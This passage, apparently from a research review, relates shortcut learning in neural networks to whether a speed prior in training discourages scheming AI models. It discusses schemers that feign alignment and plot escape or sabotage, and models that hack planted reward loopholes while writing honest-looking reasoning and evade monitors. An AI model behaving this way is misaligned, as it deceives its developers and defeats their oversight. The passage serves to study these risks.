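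Hermann and colleagues object that feature "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability. A feature can be strong because it often matches the label or because it is large.

### A proof for a nonlinear network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows starvation throughout the training of a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d random signs. The label depends on whether the first two signs differ (an "exclusive or"), and the third sign is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a share q of the examples.

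At first, both features grow at a similar proportional rate, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single sign already correlates with the label, while the initial push towards the "exclusive or" is weaker by a factor of about √d. As the margins of the examples that fit the shortcut grow, the error signal fades and the core feature almost stops growing. If exceptions are rare enough, the network misclassifies nearly all of them, even after as many training steps as it would need to learn the "exclusive or" alone.

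With more exceptions, the core feature can recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed an idealised version with a single hidden unit, in which the shortcut has settled and the core feature is still small. The core feature then grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q).

This gives 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.091 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. The core feature keeps growing in all three cases, but about 29 times more slowly with 0.1% exceptions than with 10%. This may help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the neglected half of their joined images much better when even 1% of the digits did not match the label. In simulations with 100 inputs, networks that learned the core feature also kept the shortcut, in separate hidden units.

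The "exclusive or" needs a hidden layer and the third sign does not, so a preference for features that take less computation would also predict that the network relies on the third sign. The proof does not need such a preference, because the gradients alone produce the result. To separate the explanations, researchers could use the artificial data from *Complexity Matters* (2024), in which both features can be parities. One of its settings pairs a 4-bit shortcut with a 10-bit core feature. As with Paren's parities, the longer parity is much harder to learn but takes only two more steps to compute.

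When the feature a network learns first is not the one that needs the least computation, gradient starvation favours the one learned first, however many layers it takes. It therefore fits the results for the joined images, the amplified features and the coloured digits of Nam and colleagues. It does not fully explain why the slab networks ignored a perfect 7-slab in favour of a noisy linear feature. Examples that the linear feature gets wrong have negative margins and an error signal above 0.5, so the network still had plenty of error to learn from, which it used to memorise those examples.

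### The solution with the smallest weights

Gradient descent can favour memorising exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues explained shortcut use in wider networks by the max-margin solution, which training approaches. This solution has the smallest total squared weight that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The core feature in their data was noisy, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the same thing can happen when the core feature is perfect.

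Their linear classifier had 300 inputs. One, the core input, always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of training examples. The rest were noise. The classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy was below 40% on new examples where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It could have avoided every error by using the core input alone, which takes one multiplication.

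A simplified calculation shows why the shortcut can win. Suppose that there are 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared weight is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large and needs a weight of only 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, but leaves the exceptions at a margin of −1. The classifier can raise each of them by 2 by putting small weights on the noise, which adds about

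2² · 10 / 1,000 = 0.04.

The shortcut and the memorised noise together cost about 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of the core feature. (This ignores the effect of the noise weights on the other examples, which raises the figure somewhat but leaves it far below 1.)

Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier that gives every example exactly the same margin would use only the core feature in this setting, provided that there are more examples than inputs. They therefore tested several losses that discourage large margins, including the penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over two runs. The experimenters tuned each method either with validation images whose groups they knew or without any group labels:

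| Task | Ordinary loss, groups known | Output penalty, groups known | Ordinary loss, groups unknown | Output penalty, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Blond hair | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Toxic comments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

With the ordinary loss, adjusting the learning rate and the strength of regularisation changed worst-group accuracy on the blond-hair task by more than 20 points. These settings affect which function a network learns, but not how many steps it takes to compute either feature.

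### Hard examples and slow convergence

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why classifiers in practice rely on backgrounds even when the object determines the label. This is puzzling because, if the only inputs are a core feature equal to the label and a shortcut of fixed size, and all four combinations occur in training, the max-margin solution gives the shortcut no weight.

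One answer is what they call geometric skew. In real data, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult ones. The exceptions to a shortcut are few, so fitting them through the core feature takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset that way. Let r be the ratio between the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions and the size needed for all examples. For a shortcut input of +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the max-margin weight on the shortcut lies between

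1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

The other answer, statistical skew, applies even when the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, because gradient descent takes extremely long to get there. Suppose that in the puzzle above the shortcut has size 1 and a predictivity of 0.9. In the first step, its weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the weight on the core feature. With exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss, the shortcut's weight then settles near

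½ ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.10,

while the core weight grows only like the logarithm of training time. After 100 units of time, the shortcut still has about 27% of the core feature's influence, and after a million units about 8%.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching shortcut and once with a mismatched one, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the max-margin solution, and the core feature still determined every label. Yet networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line.

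Margin-based explanations predict that training favours whichever combination of features and memorised examples needs the least weight, even if another combination is quicker to run. This fits the blond-hair networks that relied more on the shortcut as they became wider, and the Waterbirds network that fitted every exception in training but failed on new ones. It could also explain the slab networks if memorising about 2,000 exceptions took less weight than a 7-slab rule, which is unclear. The proofs cover linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure.

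### Features that training learns fastest

The neural tangent kernel approximation treats training as a set of separate processes. Each process reduces the error along one direction, called an eigenfunction, at a speed proportional to that eigenfunction's eigenvalue. Lim and colleagues define features as these eigenfunctions and show that, in linear networks, shortcuts shared by many examples have large eigenvalues.

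For clusters at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue in the notation used earlier is

v + πm²,

where v is the variance within clusters, π the cluster's share of the examples and m its distance from the origin. In the earlier example with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the network learns the large cluster nine times as fast as the small one if v is zero, though both get the same final weight. If v is 0.5, it learns the large cluster only 2.3 times as fast but gives it nearly four times the weight. A bigger gap in learning speed can therefore go with a smaller gap in final reliance, which complicates the ease-of-learning explanation. Learning a feature early does not guarantee relying on it after long training.

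This also limits what controlling margins can achieve. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the output penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the solution it would reach with squared-error loss, where the large cluster still dominates if examples vary within clusters. Such variation generally makes equal margins impossible. Puli and colleagues' result is consistent with this because their core feature takes exactly one value per class, which allows equal margins.

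Evidence from real images mainly concerns the start of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) found that, in Waterbirds, the part of the network's output that comes from the background levelled off much sooner than the part that comes from the bird. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also derives an early advantage for features that explain more of the variance. It predicts that training on the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. This account is incomplete, because LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that shortcuts can also dominate with random batches, although their proof requires large ones.

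In these kernel accounts, a feature's size, frequency and variation matter, but the number of steps needed to compute it is not a separate factor. The accounts fit large backgrounds, corner patches and amplified features best. They explain word overlap less well, because a fixed kernel cannot describe how a network builds new features, such as those for grammar, during training.

### Solutions that are easier to find

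To investigate why their networks preferred colour, Scimeca and colleagues compared how the loss changed around the weights of networks that relied on different cues. They obtained networks that used size, shape or orientation instead of colour by training on images in which only the chosen cue matched the label.

The loss stayed low over a wide, flat region around the colour solution, while the orientation solution lay in a narrower, steeper valley. The researchers also moved each trained network a random distance away from its solution and trained it again. Networks that started from the colour solution returned to colour even after large moves, but those that started from the other solutions gradually switched to colour as the moves grew. Along a low-loss path between the colour and orientation solutions, the networks used colour until close to the orientation end.

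Scimeca and colleagues explain this with a result about random weights. The probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's description length and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each additional bit of description halves this limit, so ten more bits lower it by a factor of about 1,000. Short functions can therefore occupy far more of the space, and training would be more likely to find them.

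The match with their measurements is good but not exact. Size is a simpler cue than shape by the number of parameters needed, and their convolutional network also preferred it. But the region from which training returned to the same cue was larger for shape than for size. The result about random weights is also not direct evidence about gradient descent, which does not pick solutions at random.

On this account, training should favor a short but slow rule over a long but fast lookup, which agrees with the late switch to watermarks in the study by Marty and colleagues. The amount of computation could still matter indirectly, because a function that takes many steps needs suitable weights in many layers and so may occupy less of weight space. Comparing the sizes of the regions around two solutions with equal description length but different depth would test this.

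### The cases compared

Strong preferences remained for both the amplified features and the slabs, even though the number of computing steps was equal or nearly equal. The bank of watermarks comes closest to the opposite test, since it is quick to look up but slow to learn. In most of the remaining cases, the amount of computation either varies with ease of learning or is unknown.

| Case | Predictivity | Ease of learning | Computing cost |
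|---|---|---|---|
| Texture in ImageNet | Explains much of the reliance | Mixed evidence | Unknown, since local patterns can need many layers |
| Backgrounds | Explains part of the reliance | Fits, especially early in training | Possible, but not measured |
| Amplified features | Cannot explain the excess reliance | Fits | Cannot explain it, because the steps are equal |
| Horse tag and carton watermark | May be enough | Fits | Not separated from ease of learning |
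| Bank of random watermarks | Explains the eventual switch | Explains the delay | Counts against it, but only in shallow networks |
| Word overlap | Explains the effect of added counterexamples | Fits | Plausible, but the shortcut did not clearly use fewer layers |
| 5-slabs against 7-slabs | Cannot explain the preference | Fits | Cannot explain it, because the depth is equal |
| Joined images | Cannot explain the preference | Fits | Fits the choice, but not the core features that some networks still computed |
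| Blond hair in wider networks | Explains much, together with memorisation | No clear prediction | Cannot explain it, because width adds no layers |

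## What the shortcut evidence says about a speed prior

One argument against expecting scheming is that training has a speed prior, a preference for fast computations, and that a scheming model has more to compute. To judge this argument, we need to know how heavily a speed prior would penalise extra steps, how many extra steps scheming takes, and whether a preference for shortcuts is evidence about scheming.

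### Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

The term "speed prior" comes from the theory of prediction, where a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns before it sees any data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours data with short programs. Each program p that prints the data x adds 2^(−|p|) to the probability of x, where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that this prior can give a high probability to data that take extremely long to compute. He introduced the Speed Prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and devoted a separate paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002).

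The definition uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps, so in phase 12 a program of 5 bits gets 128 steps and one of 10 bits gets 4. The prior is

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σₚ 2^(−|p|),

where the inner sum covers the programs that finish printing x in phase i. A program that needs t steps can finish in phase i only if

|p| + log₂ t ≤ i.

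The left side is program length plus the logarithm of running time, the same quantity that Levin's universal search keeps low. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, built a variant directly on it:

S(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|) / t.

Here doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. In Schmidhuber's original version, running time matters even less relative to length. Filan and colleagues show that this version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t, so one extra bit lowers a program's weight as much as quadrupling its running time.

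In both versions, all the data that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most about 1/t. For the variant, this follows because the weight 2^(−|p|) of each program slower than t is divided by at least t, and these weights add up to no more than 1. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber makes the bound plausible by noting that most of the data on a computer took microseconds to compute, and very few files took days.

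The logarithm makes small differences in speed almost irrelevant:

| Running time compared with a faster program of the same length | Added cost | Relative weight in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% longer | 0.0014 bits | 0.999 |
| 10% longer | 0.14 bits | 0.91 |
| Twice as long | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times as long | 10 bits | 0.001 |

Writers on alignment usually use "speed prior" more loosely, to mean any tendency of training to pick, from programs that perform equally well, the one that computes less. It is still unclear how strong this tendency is and which running time counts.

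### Worst-case and average time

A penalty can apply to the longest time that a program takes on any input or to its average time over all inputs. The difference matters for scheming, because a model could do its extra reasoning only when the task leaves time for it. Suppose that two programs take these (invented) numbers of steps on four inputs:

| Program | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D | Longest | Average |
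|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does only the task | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Also schemes when the task is easy | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |

Some alignment writers prefer to penalise average running time because this favours the program that does only the task, whereas a penalty on the worst case treats the two programs alike. They have suggested attaching output layers to a network's hidden layers and rewarding early answers, or letting a network run several times on the same input and penalising each run.

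Ordinary training doesn't directly favor networks with a lower worst-case or average computation time. A standard feedforward network takes the same time on every input, so the two are equal. Its number of layers acts like a limit on worst-case time because it rules out computations that need more steps, but training doesn't reward the network for staying below that limit.

### The speed argument against scheming

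Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument. It needs four premises:

1. A schemer has to do reasoning that other models don't.
2. This reasoning has a cost, either because it leaves less computation for earning reward or because training disfavours computation for its own sake.
3. The cost is larger than any advantage that scheming has, such as a simpler goal.
4. Training is sensitive to differences of this size.

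A schemer must do extra reasoning to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and must keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also have to work out how to undermine its developers in the meantime without being detected, for example by putting backdoors into code.

Carlsmith thinks that deciding to play along probably takes a schemer little computation, but that checking whether an opportunity to defect is real may take more. He compares the schemer to someone planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police keep staging fake opportunities. Active sabotage takes still more computation, just as a spy in the Manhattan Project would have found sabotaging the work harder than pretending to be loyal. A schemer can avoid the extra computation for sabotage by behaving exactly like a reward-seeking model until a clear opportunity arises.

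To compare the cost with the advantage of a simpler goal, Carlsmith imagines a feedforward network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, and the network can't start working towards reward until it has finished them, scheming uses up about

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation. On the other side, a schemer might save the parameters that another model needs to represent a goal such as honesty. He puts these at no more than a millionth of a model with a trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. It would be strange, he argues, if the smaller percentage outweighed the larger one.

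But the comparison assumes that one per cent of the parameters matters roughly as much as one per cent of the steps. The Speed Prior weighs them very differently. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, which would add a million bits to the description even at one bit each, while the extra time counts for only 0.0014 bits. The simpler goal therefore wins easily, and would win even if it saved a single bit, unless scheming doubled the running time. A speed prior with a penalty proportional to the number of steps could give the opposite answer. This calculation can't settle the matter until someone measures how real training weighs parameters against steps, and none of the shortcut studies does.

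Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy". It may not apply to models that can scheme in parallel with doing the task, or to models that can remember a decision and reuse it. He also doubts that training is precise enough for the argument to hold. Slack is his term for how much inefficiency training tolerates. With a lot of slack, differences of 0.1% in computation and 0.0001% in parameters could both be too small to affect the result. The size of the scratchpad or when developers stop training might matter more. His best guess is that the speed disadvantage of scheming outweighs its simplicity advantage, but he finds neither argument very forceful.

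### Simplicity against speed

Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) agrees in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a preference for speed counts against deception, but he expects a preference for simplicity to outweigh it. He compares models that have the same understanding of the world and the same planning ability, and differ only in their goals. A model that values exactly what its developers want needs a complicated goal, but a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it can work out what the developers want and do that for as long as it needs to.

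The deceptive model redoes this work on each input, so the result appears in its activations and takes up no space in its weights. Hubinger therefore says that the model is no more complex but must use "strictly more compute". He doesn't think developers could solve the problem by adding a speed prior. The functions that generalise best tend to be simple, and the fastest functions often aren't, so the resulting models would be less capable.

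In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk disputes the simplicity advantage. He argues that a deceptive model must represent the training objective in order to pursue it, and that an aligned model could use the same representation as its goal. If so, the two goals are about equally complex, and even a small speed penalty might determine which one training favors.

Another reader asked Hubinger how much more strongly training would have to penalize deception, and suggested two or four times as much. Hubinger replied that this is only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if deceptive and honest models were that close in almost any training setup. The extra time in Carlsmith's example shifts the odds by about a thousandth of those one or two bits.

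### Does training already favour few layers?

A commenter on a 2022 post about speed priors suggested that ordinary training is already biased towards minimal depth. The commenter cited work by Galanti and colleagues on effective depth and by Veit and colleagues on short gradient paths, and also mentioned that long chains of matrix multiplications tend to lose rank, so their output varies in fewer independent directions. This would make it hard for a network to represent a function that needs both many such steps and a varied output.

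If this is right, developers don't have to add a speed prior to training and could try to strengthen the one that already exists. The bias may not come from gradient descent, though. *Bias of SGD or the Architecture* (2024) compared trained networks with networks that had randomly sampled weights. Added depth affected both in much the same way, so the paper attributes its effects mainly to the architecture. Gradient descent did contribute to the benefits of added width.

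The architecture can still make some functions more likely than others, but that bias concerns which functions random weights tend to produce. It gives no reason to think that training finds and removes unnecessary steps. The loss of rank also depends on what the steps do. A few steps of scheming that end in a single decision, "play along", need very little variety in their output, so this mechanism might hardly penalise them.

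### What each explanation of shortcuts implies

If networks take shortcuts because shortcuts need fewer steps, this gives some support to the claim that training disfavours computation for its own sake. The best evidence is that networks chose the half of a joined image with the lower prediction depth. The important features of an ImageNet network also became readable in earlier layers, which may be further evidence. But needing fewer steps can't be the whole explanation, because networks showed an equally extreme preference between slab features that need the same depth.

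If networks take shortcuts because they learn them sooner, shortcuts give a reason to expect less scheming that doesn't depend on how fast a model computes. It depends instead on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. A model can't scheme before it understands that it is in training, and by then it may already have learned simpler ways to earn reward. Gradient starvation would then leave little error for training to correct, so there would be little pressure on the model to become a schemer.

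The order of learning can also work in the other direction. In Hubinger's path to deception, the model first pursues a proxy, something that merely correlated with reward early in training. Such a proxy is very similar to a shortcut feature, so the shortcut experiments make this first stage more plausible. He then argues that, once the model understands training, the smallest change that improves its performance is to extend the proxy into a long-term goal. The model would then behave well as a means to that goal, so training would no longer correct the proxy. The shortcut experiments don't test whether this change is the smallest one.

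If networks use shortcuts only because they predict the labels, there is no bias toward fast computation to carry over to schemers. Training would then not favor an honest model over a schemer that earns the same reward. Speed could still matter if the schemer's extra reasoning made it worse at its task, but only through the lost reward. To estimate that loss, researchers would need to measure how much a model's score falls when it has slightly less computation available, which doesn't require experiments on shortcuts.

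### Replacing a computation or adding to it

Suppose networks do take shortcuts to save steps. A network that detects grass instead of recognising the cow skips all the computation the harder task would have required. A schemer still has to do the whole task as well as an honest model does, and it has to do the scheming too. Evidence that training picks whichever of two complete solutions takes fewer steps doesn't show that it would remove a small addition from one solution.

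Closer parallels in the shortcut literature suggest that networks keep computations they don't need. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on joined images, and some of these networks could recognise clothing even though they didn't use it in their answers. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks kept the shortcut even after learning the core feature.

These leftovers may persist because removing them does not raise reward. In Carlsmith's example, ten steps out of 10,000 amount to one layer out of 1,000. If a task needs 900 layers, a schemer needs 901, which leaves 99 unused. The extra layer lowers reward only when the task could have used all 1,000, or when the scheming takes units that the task needs. If the network can decide to play along while it is still reading the input, reward might not fall even on a task that needs every layer. So any loss of reward is likely to appear only on the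 hardest inputs, and only if the model schemes on those too.

### How small a difference can training notice?

The depth differences that researchers have studied are far larger than 0.1%. Baldock and colleagues probed ResNet-18 at the input, after the first normalisation, after each of the eight blocks and at the output. That gives 11 positions, so an image's prediction depth can change only in steps of a tenth of the network. For VGG16 they probed the input, the 13 convolutions and the output, so each step is about 7% of the network.

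In Murali and colleagues' experiments with joined images, the smallest gap that gave a clear result was 1.7 layers, between digits and clothing. This is 12% to 17% of the network, depending on the architecture, if the probes were in the same places. With a gap of 1.1 layers, or 8% to 11%, the result varied widely between runs. For the chest drains, the gap was about 22 of 121 layers. Applying these findings to scheming means assuming that a preference visible with a gap of around 10% of the network still operates when the gap is a hundredth of that size.

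The contrast is weaker if training responds to the number of layers saved rather than their share of the network. Saving one layer out of 1,000 would then be comparable to the smallest gap in these experiments. But the results at that gap were inconsistent, and the hundred training runs of BERT showed that chance can easily hide a small preference.

### A speed prior would favour shortcuts too

Suppose that developers add a penalty on computation because they hope to discourage scheming. The same penalty applies to the rule that they want the model to learn. Take a shortcut that needs 3 layers, an intended rule that needs 15, and scheming that adds 1 layer (all invented numbers). With a charge of λ per layer, the intended rule costs

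15λ − 3λ = 12λ

more than the shortcut, while the schemer costs only λ more than the honest model. The penalty therefore discourages the intended rule twelve times as much as it discourages scheming.

If both rules fit the training data perfectly, any positive λ favours the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong for 5% of the examples and each error counts as 1, the intended rule is favoured only when λ is below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. With λ that small, the speed penalty on a schemer is no larger than the error penalty on an honest model that makes four extra mistakes per thousand examples.

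A very strong speed prior favors lookup tables, which are fast but useless on new inputs. Developers could guard against this by testing on varied data and rejecting models that fail. But a shortcut passes the usual tests, so they would need data on which the shortcut fails, and they could then use that data to correct it without a speed prior.

Averting scheming would not be enough to make the model safe either. A model that earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading may compute less than one that does the task properly, in which case a speed prior would favour it.

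### Reasoning models that find a loophole

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering allow a more direct test of a speed prior than image classifiers do, because their running time isn't fixed. Each additional word requires another pass through the model's layers, so a model could use much less computation by taking a shortcut and stopping early.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version of the mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem number. In another, the grading program accepted any negative number as correct. The models learned to exploit both loopholes, often while writing reasoning that looked like an honest solution.

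The experimenters measured how much of their reasoning the models needed by cutting it off at various points, forcing an answer, and recording the average reward. Models that used a loophole could get the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models that didn't use one needed most of it. In one mathematics test, this measure identified the exploited loopholes almost perfectly.

The loopholes allowed the models to write less, but they didn't. In the mathematics task with the disguised answer, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way during training whether or not a model was exploiting the loophole. With the other loophole, some models worked through a whole problem and then put a minus sign in front of the result, although any negative number would have earned the same reward. If training strongly favored less computation, the unnecessary reasoning should have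 disappeared.

The one exception was the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which stopped reasoning altogether on programming problems when the grading program accepted any solution that contained the word "else". Wang and colleagues describe no reward for brevity, so the result concerns only the bias of training, not the effect of a deliberate penalty on length.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, found the same early commitment with a different measure. After each reasoning step, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers. When an answer depended on a hint or a flaw in the grading, the model tended to settle on it early and then write a justification. The pattern was common but not universal. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model given a hidden hint, the measure separated shortcut answers from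 honest ones with an AUC of 0.87 in mathematics and 0.77 in programming.

Early commitment shows that a model could have stopped sooner, but not that it took the shortcut for that reason. A model that finds the answer in the prompt has it from the start, whatever caused it to use the prompt. In one setting from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. The experimenters had not trained the model on such hints, so its early confidence can't reflect a preference learned from such training.

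In an appendix, Wang and colleagues come closer to varying how much computation a shortcut takes. They replaced the answer in the prompt with a small calculation that took one to three extra steps, such as "3x3+3" for 12. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to use the plain answer within a few training steps and took longer to learn each more complicated version, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward with all of them. The added calculation delayed the shortcut without preventing it, as the ease-of-learning explanation predicts. But even the longest calculation was probably much shorter than solving the problem without the shortcut, so a preference for less computation would have led to the same final result.

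Researchers could separate the two explanations with a loophole that takes more written steps than the honest solution but that models discover sooner. If models adopted the loophole and kept it, they would be favoring ease of discovery over speed. Researchers could then add a small penalty for each word and raise it until the models switched. The penalty at that point would also measure the exchange rate missing from Carlsmith's sum.

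The multi-step hints also made loopholes easier to detect, which matters for scheming. When a loophole required some calculation, the model had to write the calculation down, and a larger language model that read the reasoning could detect the loophole. The larger model often missed loopholes that required no calculation. Long deliberation about whether to escape might leave similar traces, but the ten serial steps in Carlsmith's example fit into about one layer, so a model could take them without writing anything.
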